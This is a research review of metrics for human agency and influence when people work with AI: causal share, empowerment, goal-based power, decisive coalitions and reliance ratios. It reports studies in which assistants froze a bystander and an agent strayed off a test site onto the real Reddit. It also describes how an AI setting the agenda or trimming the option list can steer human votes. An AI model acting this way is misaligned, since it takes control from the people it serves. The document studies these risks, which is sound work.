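A doctor who accepts every AI diagnosis has a causal share of zero, whether she accepts them unread or examines each patient, studies the diagnosis and finds that the evidence supports it. In the kidney trial, each time a doctor corrected a wrong answer after seeing a correct suggestion, the final answers moved closer to the AI's, which tended to lower the doctors' measured share. Separating good reasons for agreement from bad ones takes other measures, such as ratios of right to wrong reliance.

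The measure fairly describes a person's unique contribution to the cases studied, but it may not hold for the next thousand patients. If the first doctor always reached the AI's diagnosis, the hospital would have got the same diagnoses without her. But if the AI made no mistakes during the study, a doctor who would have caught one had no chance to show it.

Random behaviour raises the human's share. Someone who tossed a coin to choose each final answer would have a share of 1, the maximum, and a team score of about 50%. Less extreme noise, such as slips of the mouse, would also count as human influence. If the person in the 1,000-case example kept their own answer in 25 of the 320 disagreements, chosen at random, they would be right in about 5 and wrong in about 20. The team would get about 884 right answers, and the person's share would still be 0.17.

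The causal share is a bad target because an employer could raise it by installing a worse AI. In the inspection task, replacing the strong system with the weak one raised the weak inspectors' measured share from 46% to 77%.

The measure also rests on association, so it can misrepresent cause. In the 1,000-case example, a person who keeps every first answer has a share of 0.90. They chose each answer before seeing the AI's, so the AI had no effect on them and their share should be 1. The share is lower because the human and the AI are often right about the same cases, which makes the AI's answers useful for predicting the human's.

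The distortion grows as the human and the system become more accurate. In the inspection task, a good inspector who ignored the strong system's light would get a share of only about 0.77. If the human and the system were both perfect and worked independently, they would always agree, so the formula would give the human a share of zero.

Researchers can fix this by varying the AI's output themselves. On selected test cases, they could toss a coin to decide which of the two answers the AI displays. The displayed answer would then be unrelated to the correct one, so any association between it and the person's final answer would come from the person responding to it. Someone who ignored the AI would get a share of 1, apart from sampling error.

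In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment, the experimenters also chose when the chatbot would be wrong. Participants were about 40 percentage points more accurate on puzzles where the chatbot was right, so if the two sets were equally hard, changing the chatbot's answer changed the result on about 40% of puzzles. But people who notice many bad answers may start to trust the AI less, so deliberate errors should be limited to a small part of the work. Doctors also can't show false diagnoses to colleagues who are treating real patients.

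Experimenters also have to record everything the AI displays. Suppose the person in the 1,000-case example overrode the AI in exactly the 25 cases where it reported low confidence. The share is 0.17 if *Y* includes only the AI's answers, but zero if *Y* also includes the confidence reports, because anyone who saw the AI's screen could have predicted every override. The general version of the formula therefore includes the automation's measurements and estimated probabilities as well as its recommended action.

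### Attributing a single decision

An average over many cases can't show who caused one bad decision. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) begins with the Swiss bank UBS, which lost more than $2 billion to a trader's unauthorised deals in 2011. An inquiry found that the bank had failed to act on an earlier warning from its own risk systems, and its chief executive resigned. Whether the people who ignored the warning acted unreasonably depends partly on how often such warnings are false.

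Douer and Meyer propose two measures for cases like this, where a human made the final choice. One compares the probability a person should have reached from all the evidence with the probabilities they would have reached from the system's information alone and from their own alone. If *D* is a standard measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities, the human's share of the information is

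*D*(combined, system only) / [*D*(combined, system only) + *D*(combined, human only)].

For example, suppose a doctor's own examination suggests a 30% chance of disease, and the AI's output suggests 90%. If the two pieces of evidence are independent and the odds were even beforehand, the combined probability is about 79%. Its Jensen-Shannon distance is about 0.13 from the AI's figure and 0.43 from the doctor's, so the doctor's share is 0.13 / (0.13 + 0.43), or about 0.23. The doctor can get this share of the credit even if she follows the AI, which partly answers the objection about agreement. But the calculation assumes that she combined the evidence correctly, because nobody can observe the probabilities in her head.

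The other measure compares the person's action with the best available one. If the chosen action has an expected value of *U* and the best one has *U*\*, the reasonableness score is e^*U* / e^*U*\*. The best action scores 1, and an action one unit worse scores about 0.37. The score depends heavily on the size of the unit. With units a tenth as large, the action that scored 0.37 would be 10 units worse than the best and score almost zero, so investigators need to agree on a scale before they judge anyone.

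In *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) compare each error with what would have happened under a different arrangement, such as a human making every decision alone. They use a structural causal model, a set of equations describing how each part of a system depends on the others, and replace one equation to see what would change.

Qi and colleagues tested this on chest X-rays. A weaker AI model diagnosed pneumonia when it was confident and passed uncertain cases to a "doctor", played by a stronger AI model. The system made 158 errors. Working alone, the doctor would have avoided 73 of them and still made the other 85. Qi and colleagues held the doctor responsible for only two errors, both on cases that the weaker model had passed on.

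Qi and colleagues assigned the other 156 to the weaker model and the designers of its rule for requesting help. For 83 of these, asking for help would have changed nothing, because the doctor would also have been wrong. The researchers justify the assignment by a standard of good conduct, that an AI should ask for help when unsure, and accept that this assigns more than the actual causal effect. Because the doctor was software, the experiment also leaves out the possibility that an AI's diagnosis could sway a human reviewer.

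The same comparison works for the 1,000-case example. Of the team's 101 wrong answers, 48 came after the person had first answered correctly, so they would not have happened if the first answers had stood, while the other 53 would have happened anyway. But following the AI also corrected 247 errors. Qi and colleagues' overall measure of blameworthiness counts only an increase in the chance of a bad outcome, so introducing the AI scores zero, even though following it caused 48 mistakes. The figures depend on people trying as hard on their first answers as they would without help, which the doctors in the kidney trial may not have done.

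Asking observers who caused an outcome would be simpler than measuring the human's contribution, but their answers depend on more than what the human and the AI each did. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) found that participants assigned more causality and blame to the human than to the AI, even when both had taken the same action. They also tended to see the AI's developer as a strong cause, which reduced how much they attributed to the human user. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision*, participants considered a fictional human reviewer less responsible when the AI had a larger role. The scenarios also described how much authority the reviewer had, so the experiment can't separate the effect of that authority from the effect of the AI's role.

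Even formal definitions of responsibility disagree. *On Quantitative Analysis of Responsibility in Multiagent Systems* (Mu and Oren, 2026) defines passive responsibility as being able to prevent an outcome by acting differently while everyone else's actions stay the same. By that definition, the person in the 1,000-case example is responsible for all 101 wrong answers, because typing the other answer would have prevented each one. An older measure, discussed by Douer and Meyer (2018), scores a person's responsibility as 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of other changes needed before that person's choice would make a difference. The person types the final answer, so *N* is 0 and their responsibility is 1 in every case, compared with a causal share of 0.17. The higher figure assumes that the software would have accepted whatever the person typed.

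## Could the human still have changed the outcome?

The causal share measures the influence a person exerted and leaves out power they kept but did not use. To measure that power, researchers have to consider what would have happened if the person had acted differently, including in ways they never tried.

The best-known measure of this is empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. It is the most information, in bits, that a person's choice of action *A* can carry about a later state *S*′:

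empowerment = max over *p*(*a*) of I(*A*; *S*′), where I(*A*; *S*′) = H(*S*′) − H(*S*′|*A*).

The mutual information, I, measures how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the state. The maximum is over every possible way of choosing an action, *p*(*a*), so it doesn't depend on how the person actually chooses.

Suppose a player in Hong and colleagues' cooking game can use the next few moves to end up with an onion, a tomato, a plate or nothing. If the moves work reliably, H(*S*′|*A*) is zero. H(*S*′) is greatest when all four results are equally likely, so the player's empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the AI partner then blocks the onions and plates, two possible results remain, and the player's empowerment falls to 1 bit. The team score still rises because the player picks up more tomatoes, which earn double.

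The answer depends on how far ahead one looks. If the player can walk round the AI in ten steps, they have lost a bit over the next three steps and perhaps nothing over the next twenty.

In the 1,000-case example, the person can enter either answer after seeing the AI's, so they have 1 bit of empowerment in every case. They would still have 1 bit if they never overrode the AI. If the software locked in the AI's answer, they would have zero bits. If it switched their answer 10% of the time, whichever answer they typed, they would have about 0.53 bits.

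The maximum is hard to compute when people can take many actions in a row, so recent studies mostly use "effective empowerment", the mutual information calculated from how people actually behave. In the 1,000-case example, effective empowerment after the AI has answered is H(*Z*|*Y*) = 0.17 bits, the same quantity as the numerator of the causal share. Despite its name, effective empowerment therefore measures exerted influence, and it could fall either because the AI took options away or because the person became more predictable.

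### Assistants trained to empower

Klyubin and colleagues intended empowerment as a motive for an agent with no particular task. In 2017, Salge and Polani proposed that robots should also keep people's empowerment high, as part of a replacement for Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. In *AvE* (2020), Du and colleagues reported what they believed was the first test with real users of an assistant based on this idea. In their example, heavy objects block a person's way down a hallway. A robot could clear a path or carry the person. Either would get them to the other end, but clearing a path would also let them stop or turn back.

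*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies this to an assistant that suggests code while a programmer types. The paper argues that people exert little influence when they write boilerplate, because anyone could predict it. The assistant should therefore write the predictable parts and stop where the programmer has a real choice.

They trained the assistant on programs that people had already written, without asking anyone for feedback. Starting at a random point in a program, a language model estimates the probability of each piece of text that follows. The training example ends before the cumulative probability, which is the product of these estimates, falls below a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 50% and the next four pieces have probabilities of 95%, 90%, 80% and 30%. The cumulative probabilities are 95%, 86%, 68% and 21%, so the assistant learns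 to write the first three pieces and leave the fourth to the programmer.

In a study with 18 people, 78% preferred this assistant to a strong alternative. It made 38% fewer suggestions, but participants accepted them 31% more often and deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted. In simulations where another language model played the programmer, the assistant nearly tripled the success rate on hard problems compared with an assistant given ordinary fine-tuning.

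These are good results for usefulness, but Ellis and colleagues did not measure whether programmers had more power over the finished code. An assistant that suggests only predictable text is almost bound to get more acceptances, and a predictable choice can still be important. The person in the 1,000-case example ends up with the AI's answer 97.5% of the time, so an assistant trained this way would fill in that answer. The person could still reject it, but would make the 12 right overrides only if they stopped to do so.

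### Estimating empowerment from text

In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) estimated effective empowerment from written records of what an agent saw and did. Their method trains neural networks to identify which later observation followed an earlier one, with and without the agent's action as an input. The more the action improves the identification, the higher the estimate of the agent's influence. In small puzzles where they could calculate the true values, the estimates correlated with those values at 0.80 to 0.94.

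The agents were AI systems, and the aim was to measure their capability, but the method needs only text. A researcher could try it on the human's half of a chat log. It would be most useful for finding moments when power changes hands. When an agent had to find and enter a password to use a shop's administration pages, valid entries averaged 0.27 bits and invalid ones −0.09. (Mutual information can't really be negative, so the second figure also shows the size of the approximation error.)

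Song and colleagues also found high empowerment scores that had little to do with useful control. In one set of tasks, a model left the test website for the real Reddit in 40% of its attempts, which raised its estimated empowerment even though it failed the tasks. In a customer-service test, small models invented invalid commands and got varied error messages, which the measure counted as influence. A confused person who gets different useless replies to different inputs could look influential for the same reason.

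### Empowering one person at another's expense

An AI partner that empowers one member of a team may disempower the others. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 400 randomly generated layouts, each a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. A simulated user and a simulated bystander walked to goals that reappeared elsewhere once reached. The assistant learned either to maximise the user's effective empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. The researchers compared the bystander's effective empowerment, three steps ahead, with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random.

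**Share of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander, from Yang and colleagues**

| What the assistant could do | Maximised user's empowerment | Inferred user's goal |
|---|---:|---:|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

An assistant that could only push boxes sometimes stopped on the bystander's goal. Assistants that inferred goals and had the ability to freeze the bystander used it when the bystander moved near the user. Yang and colleagues think this is because the bystander's movements interfered with the goal the assistants were pursuing for the user. Assistants that used the empowerment calculation had less reason to freeze anyone, because the calculation assumed that the bystander would move at random.

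Comparing the assistant with a random one inflates some of these rates. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner and the assistant never moved the box. This counts as disempowerment because a random assistant would occasionally have moved it, even though an assistant that did nothing would have left the bystander just as trapped.

When the assistant's objective also included the bystander's empowerment, with equal weight, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of the 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. It did not change significantly in the rest. The user also earned less reward.

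### Options nobody wants

Empowerment counts every distinguishable result, whether or not anyone wants it. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that this is a flaw, using an example in which a person has four possible goals and three steps. One robot blocks all four goals but leaves the person seven switches that affect nothing they care about. They can flip one switch or none at each step, so they have 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. A second robot freezes the switches and lets the person reach any goal at any step. That allows only 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 histories, or 3.70 bits, so a robot that maximised empowerment would block the goals and leave the switches free.

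In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) reply to this objection with a measure based on goals. For each goal *g* that a person might have, they estimate *C*(*g*), the probability that the person would attain it if they tried, with a discount for delay. With the setting they favour,

power = log₂ Σ *C*(*g*)².

Someone who can certainly attain any one of four goals has 2 bits, as before. The useless switches add no bits. Squaring the probabilities favors reliable options, so two certain goals give 1 bit, while four goals with a 50% chance each give 0 bits.

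This measure also allows for people's mistakes. Suppose that someone with *k* options picks the one they want with probability 7.4/(7.4 + *k* − 1). With six options, they succeed 60% of the time and have about 1.1 bits of power. With 20 options, they succeed 28% of the time and have about 0.65 bits of power, although their empowerment has risen from 2.6 bits to 4.3. So an AI partner can reduce someone's power by showing them too many options.

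The measure requires someone to write a list of goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that an AI system trained to maximise the measure could exploit the choice of list. This is less of a worry in a study, where researchers can ask people what they might want and finalise the list before the AI is involved. Using the measure as a training target has other odd consequences. Heitzig and Potham calculate that their robot would usually let a person pause it but disable a button that would destroy it, because permanently losing the robot's help would reduce the person's power.

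They also propose a way of combining several people's power that, unlike a simple sum, doesn't let one person's gain freely offset another's loss. At one setting, if a person loses their last yes-or-no choice, no gain to three teammates who each started with one such choice can make up for it.

For systems already in use, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest comparing how often people get what they wanted with how often they would get it by chance. Suppose there are four equally common goals and each session achieves exactly one, so the chance rate is 25%. If people get what they wanted 90% of the time, the results carry at least 1.37 of a possible 2 bits of information about what they wanted. If an AI partner steers everyone to one goal, such as tomato soup, only the quarter who wanted it are satisfied, and the guaranteed minimum falls to zero bits. The comparison requires a record of what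 each person wanted, preferably made before the AI could influence their choice.

### Who can settle a group's decision

When several people and AIs decide together, there may be no single member who can change the result alone. Moon and Boudreaux therefore model groups with social choice theory, the mathematics of collective decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle the outcome by agreeing. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. Their metrics are the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones and who is in them.

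A committee might have three humans and two AIs. At first, the AIs only advise, and a majority of the humans decides. Then the committee gives each AI a vote, and a majority of all five decides.

**A committee before and after its AIs get votes (invented example)**

| | Only humans vote | All five vote |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive coalitions | 16 | 16 |
| Decisive coalitions with only one human | 0 | 3 |
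| Minimal coalitions | 3 | 10 |
| Members in each minimal coalition | 2 | 3 |
| Who is in the minimal coalitions | Two humans in all 3 | Three humans in 1; two humans and an AI in 6; one human and both AIs in 3 |

Two humans who agree can no longer settle anything by themselves, while one human can now do so with both AIs. This might still look like power becoming more widely shared, because the number of decisive coalitions doesn't change and the minimal ones get larger.

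The humans have even less influence if the AIs are copies of one model and always vote alike. The AIs then need only one human on their side to win, whereas all three humans must agree to outvote them. If each human votes yes or no at random, a given human's vote changes the result half the time under the old rule. Under the new rule, with the AIs voting as a pair, a given human's vote changes the result a quarter of the time and the pair's vote changes it three quarters of the time. The coalition counts don't show this because they treat the AIs as two independent members.

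Giving AIs votes is one of three routes by which Moon and Boudreaux think people lose agency. Another is removing humans from the group, and the third is agenda control. They describe the end state as a single minimal coalition that is decisive for every choice. A committee in which all three humans must agree also has a single minimal coalition, so the number alone is no cause for alarm without knowing who the members are. (They also suggest minimum levels of human participation for high-stakes decisions.)

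### Votes that humans win and still lose

An AI with no vote can still control the result if it sets the agenda. Prasad's *Rational group decision making* gives the classic example of three voters choosing among options A, B and C. The first ranks them A > B > C, the second B > C > A, and the third C > A > B, so majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Suppose three humans with these preferences vote on two options, and then on the winner against the third. An AI assistant chooses the order. To make C win, it puts A against B first. A wins, and then C beats A by two votes to one. The assistant can make A or B win in the same way, by putting that option last.

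The voters might anticipate this. If C is last, they know that it would beat A but lose to B, so the first vote is in effect between C and B, and a majority backs B. But the AI can allow for that by putting A last. The first vote is then in effect between A and C, and C wins. Humans cast every vote, two of the three are enough to win each one, and all three of Moon and Boudreaux's metrics are the same as on a committee with no AI.

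This can happen with other preferences too. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) considers an odd number of voters who decide by majority and whose preferences are all known. It proves that an agenda setter with no vote has dictatorial power if it can choose proposals as the voting goes along and preferences meet a condition the paper calls manipulability. Letting humans make proposals too may not help. *Democratic Policy Making with Real-Time Agenda Setting* (Bernheim, Rangel and Rayo, 2002) shows that in some common kinds of problem, such as deciding who gets what, the last proposer is effectively a dictator whenever enough people have had a chance to propose. A committee that lets its AI draft the final version may be making the AI the last proposer.

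Those results depend on majorities that disagree with one another in the right way and a setter who knows what people want. An AI can change the outcome by leaving options out even when neither condition holds. If all three humans prefer C but the AI's shortlist contains only A and B, they will choose A, since two of them prefer it to B. If the AI adds a third option that nobody would accept, their empowerment as a group is log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits, the same as if C were on the list. The goal-based measure would fall only if the researchers knew to include C among the goals.

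A study of agenda control needs a list of options that the AI did not write. Researchers can have some people list options before they see the AI's shortlist, then count how many of those options the shortlist omits and how often the group would have chosen an omitted one. In the RAND interview, Boudreaux describes an individual version of this method, which is to write down ideas before asking a model anything, out of worry about accepting whatever it offers.

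## Does the human follow the AI for good reasons?

A person who can override an AI still has to know when to do so. Researchers usually study this through reliance, or acting on the AI's output. They call reliance appropriate when a person follows correct output and rejects wrong output, but they disagree on how to measure it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments. Sixteen reported the accuracy of the final answers, thirteen a rate of over-reliance, and eight how often people agreed with the AI. These measures can give very different impressions of the same person.

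**Reliance measures for the 1,000-case example (invented data)**

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---:|
| Agreement rate | Final answers that match the AI's, out of all cases | 975/1,000 = 97.5% |
| Switch rate | Switches to the AI's answer, out of all disagreements | 295/320 = 92% |
| Right advice accepted | Switches to the AI's answer, out of cases where only the AI was right at first | 247/260 = 95% |
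| Wrong advice rejected | First answers kept, out of cases where only the human was right at first | 12/60 = 20% |

The agreement rate is the least informative measure. The person and the AI gave the same answer in 680 cases before the person saw the AI's answer, so someone who ignored the AI would still agree with it 68% of the time. The switch rate excludes those cases, which brings it closer to measuring the AI's influence. But someone who always defers to the AI has a switch rate of 100%, whether the AI is excellent or useless.

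For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as how far people shift towards the AI's answer on a continuous scale:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate).

If a person guesses that a tower is 100 metres tall, the AI estimates 160, and the person settles on 145, the weight on the AI's estimate is 45/60 = 0.75. The best weight depends on how accurate each one is. Suppose both are right on average, their errors are independent, and the standard deviation of the errors is 20 metres for the person and 10 for the AI. The best weight is then 20²/(20² + 10²) = 0.8. Always adopting the AI's estimate would be slightly less accurate on average than using this weight, even though the AI is more accurate than the person. The weight alone doesn't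 show whether a particular shift was wise, and it becomes erratic when the two initial estimates are close together.

### Telling right advice from wrong

The last two measures in the table come from *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023), which calls them relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Both measures exclude cases where the person and the AI agreed at first, because nobody can tell whose judgement the person relied on in those cases.

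Researchers have to read the two ratios together. Someone who switches at random in 30% of disagreements will reject 70% of wrong advice, but will also accept only 30% of right advice, so the 70% is not evidence of good judgement. A simple correction is to subtract the rate of following wrong advice from the rate of following right advice. In the 1,000-case example, that is 95% − 80%, or 15 percentage points, so the person can tell good advice from bad to some extent.

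This changes how to read Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, in which 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Without explanations, participants accepted 29.6% of right advice and 28.1% of wrong advice, a difference of 1.5 points, so they could hardly tell the two apart. The researchers took the 72% of wrong advice that participants rejected as a sign that people could recognise it. When the words that influenced the AI were highlighted, participants accepted 38.9% of right advice and 30.6% of wrong advice, a difference of about 8 points. That looks like an improvement, but the researchers tested each ratio separately, and the evidence for the rise in accepted advice was borderline.

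Explanations can also raise a reliance score just by making people more compliant. If the AI is usually right, following it more often raises the score whether or not people have become better at judging its advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, and there was no detectable difference between how explanations affected following right advice and how they affected following wrong advice.

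*Beyond AI advice* (2026) separates compliance from judgement with the signal-detection method that Douer and Meyer used for weapon operators. Let *z* convert a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. The person in the 1,000-case example then has

sensitivity = *z*(0.95) − *z*(0.80) = 1.64 − 0.84 = 0.80

bias = −[*z*(0.95) + *z*(0.80)]/2 = −1.24.

Sensitivity is zero for someone who can't tell right advice from wrong. A negative bias is a general tendency to accept advice. A bias of zero is best when the human and the AI are about equally accurate, but a tendency to accept makes sense when the AI is much more accurate.

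Published rates of over-reliance may also have different denominators. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams of people answered questions with AI help. They missed 3.9% of the opportunities for the AI to correct them, and the AI misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they were right at first. The person in the 1,000-case example would score 48/700, or 7%, on the second measure, because its denominator includes cases where the AI was also right. Counting only the cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong gives 48/60, or 80%.

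Leaving out initial agreement is also a problem because agreement can itself influence people. When one AI confirmed a team's wrong answer in *AI, Take the Wheel*, the rate of missed corrections rose to 64.5%. In 40 of the 1,000 cases in the example, the human and the AI are both wrong at first. The AI's agreement may have kept the person from reconsidering, but neither of Schemmer and colleagues' ratios would reflect this.

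The ratios also leave out "I don't know" answers. In an experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to AI advice reduced such answers by about 16 percentage points and accuracy by about 18, while confidence rose by about 46 points on a 100-point scale. Someone who switches from "I don't know" to the AI's wrong answer has lost something important, but the ratios do not count the case because the person was not right at first.

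### Good reasons and good outcomes

All these ratios are based on whether the advice turned out to be correct. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that this is unfair to the person deciding. Suppose an AI gives the same advice on two identical loan applications, and one borrower repays while the other defaults. Following the AI would count as appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, although nobody could have told the two applications apart.

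Fok and Weld prefer to judge the strategy. By their definition, people should follow the AI when they can expect it to do better than they would. People might base that expectation on the AI's past accuracy, on the case (experienced photographers override automatic exposure in snow), or on the type of advice (the AI may seldom raise false alarms, for example). Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves the decision only when it helps the person verify the answer. A path drawn through a maze does this, but a list of the words that most influenced the AI's answer usually doesn't.

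If the person in the 1,000-case example knows only the two accuracy rates, they should follow the AI every time. They would then reject 0% of wrong advice, the worst possible score on that ratio. A low score is evidence of poor judgement only if the person had some way to recognise the errors.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) turn this idea into a calculation in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They compare the person with a rational decision-maker who sees the same information, knows how often the human and the AI are right in each kind of case, and chooses between their answers.

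Suppose 40 of the 320 disagreements in the example involve blurred images, and the human is right in 30 of those and the AI in 10. In the other 280, the human is right in 30 and the AI in 250. A rational decision-maker would override the AI in all 40 disagreements over blurred images and follow it in the other 280.

**Right answers for different decision-makers (invented data)**

| Decision-maker | Right answers |
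|---|---:|
| Always follows the AI | 900 |
| Overrides the AI on all 40 blurred images | 920 |
| Overrides the AI on 25 of the blurred images | 912.5 on average |
| The person in the example, who overrides 25 times | 899 |

The person follows the AI in 92% of disagreements, slightly more than the ideal of 87.5%. This excess reliance loses 920 − 912.5 = 7.5 right answers, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. The person loses another 912.5 − 899 = 13.5 by overriding the AI in the wrong cases, which Guo and colleagues call discrimination loss. Both losses are divided by the 20 right answers that a rational decision-maker could add to the score of the better of the human and the AI, which gives 0.375 and 0.675. Telling this person to trust the AI less would help a little, but teaching them to notice blurred images would help more.

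The person would have got one more answer right by always following the AI. But a simple count of errors makes over-reliance look like the main problem, because the person lost 48 right answers by following wrong advice and 13 by rejecting right advice. Guo and colleagues point out that researchers often meet this contradiction when a team does worse than the AI alone.

Their method depends on an assumption about what the person could have known. If the person could have recognised every AI error that they had not made themselves, the benchmark would be 960 right answers and the best use of 25 overrides would give 925. Reliance loss would be 35 right answers and discrimination loss 26, so relying too much would become the larger problem. Real cases, such as written reviews, are often unique, and a calculation that treats each one as its own category assumes that the rational decision-maker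 already knows the outcome. Guo and colleagues used this generous benchmark for their main results and confirmed the conclusions with one that groups similar cases.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that the AI's explanations made people rely on it too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did rely on it more than was ideal, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss in performance came from accepting advice on the wrong questions.

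### Better AI leaves fewer errors to learn from

To measure whether someone resists bad advice, researchers need cases where the AI is wrong and the person was right at first. The 1,000-case example has 60 such cases, because the AI makes 100 errors and the person is right at first in 60% of them. If a better AI made only 10 errors and that percentage stayed the same, researchers would have only six cases for measuring the person's resistance.

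**Evidence about resistance to wrong advice in 1,000 cases (invented data)**

| AI errors | Cases where only the human was right at first | Wrong advice rejected | 95% confidence interval |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 60 | 12 (20%) | 12% to 32% |
| 50 | 30 | 6 (20%) | 10% to 37% |
| 10 | 6 | 1 (17%) | 3% to 56% |

With six cases, researchers can't tell whether the person almost never resists bad advice or resists it more than half the time. The better AI would provide 296 cases where only it was right. If the person accepted its advice in 95% of them, the interval would be about 92% to 97%. (The intervals use Wilson's method, which suits small samples.) So as AI improves, researchers can measure precisely how readily people accept good advice, but they learn very little about how people handle bad advice, where their judgement matters most.

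Getting back to 60 informative errors would take 10,000 cases. A doctor who sees 20 a day would need 500 working days, and the AI would probably have changed by then. Researchers can pool data from many doctors, but an average rejection rate of 20% could mean that every doctor rejects a fifth of wrong advice or that a fifth of doctors reject all of it. The problem may also be worse than it appears in the table, because a very good AI's remaining errors may be on cases that people find hard too.

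Schemmer and colleagues used an AI that was 86% accurate, but they chose reviews so that it was wrong on half of them. This gives plenty of evidence about how people respond to wrong advice. However, people should rely less on an AI that is wrong half the time than on the one they would use at work.

### Asking for a first answer

Schemmer and colleagues' ratios require people to answer before they see the AI's advice, as they did in 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review. Answering first can change behaviour, because it makes people think about the case on their own. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) used first answers partly for this reason, arguing that people have less incentive to engage when the advice appears alongside the question, which can make over-reliance artificially high. Whether the higher rate is artificial depends on when people see the advice at work.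 If radiologists normally see the AI's marks as soon as the scan opens, an experiment that hides the marks at first will probably make radiologists look more independent than they are.

Guo and colleagues compared the two arrangements using data from Fogliato and colleagues, whose participants predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy between people who answered first and people who saw the AI's prediction immediately. In the reanalysis, people who answered first had a lower reliance loss, meaning they followed the AI about as often as they should have. Their discrimination loss was slightly higher, so they were no better at choosing when to follow it.

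Researchers can avoid collecting first answers by comparing people who have the AI with people who don't. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, people with access to the chatbot scored about 14 points below people without it when the chatbot was wrong. Researchers can use that gap to estimate the harm from wrong advice without interrupting anyone's work, but they can't tell from it who would have been right alone. A study that needs individual ratios could ask a random half of the participants for first answers. If the two halves then gave different final answers, the researchers would know that asking had changed what they were trying to measure.

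### Do teams beat their better member?

If people followed good advice and rejected bad advice, teams would often do better than either member alone. The standard evidence on this is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of experiments dating from 2020 to mid-2023. On average, teams did better than humans alone by 0.64 standard deviations but worse than the better member, human or AI, by 0.23. When the human was the better member, teams did better than the human alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, they did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

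Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. In one experiment on identifying birds, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 81% and the team 90%. This fits the idea of discrimination loss, but the comparison across experiments can't establish it. A simpler explanation is that when the AI is far better than the person, even an ideal person can add little. In a hotel-review experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, combining the human's and the AI's answers perfectly would barely have improved on the AI alone.

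Newer AI has not changed the overall result. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. Human-AI teams beat humans alone by 0.53 standard deviations but did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35, or 0.20 without outlying experiments. Only 54 experiments allowed the second comparison, because most studies did not test the AI alone. The review also includes only peer-reviewed work, which lags behind the latest models. Teams did better when humans and AI handled different parts of a task, though the researchers warn that other features of those experiments might explain the difference.

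Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, offer a mathematical explanation for some of these losses, in which a more capable AI can even make a team less accurate. In their model, the human and the AI each hold pieces of evidence, and λ is the share of the AI's evidence that the human already has. A worker who treats the AI's answer as independent counts the shared evidence twice. If the human has an amount of evidence *h* and the AI has *a*, and the worker gives both full weight, the team's accuracy is

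Φ[(*h* + *a*) / √(2(*h* + *a* + 2λ*a*))],

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. The 2λ*a* is the penalty for double-counting.

Suppose the human is right 76.0% of the time alone (*h* = 1) and already has 90% of the AI's evidence. With an AI that is right 58.8% of the time (*a* = 0.1), the team is right 75.4% of the time. With a better AI that is right 64.7% of the time (*a* = 0.286), the team's accuracy falls to 75.1%, because the better AI adds more evidence that gets double-counted and too little new evidence to make up for it.

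In the model, a more capable AI can lower the team's accuracy, but the effect is small here and occurs only when the AI is weak. For a worker who ignores the overlap entirely, the formula implies that it occurs only while the AI is less accurate than the worker. Once the AI is more accurate than the worker, improving it further helps the team, but the team can still be less accurate than the AI alone.

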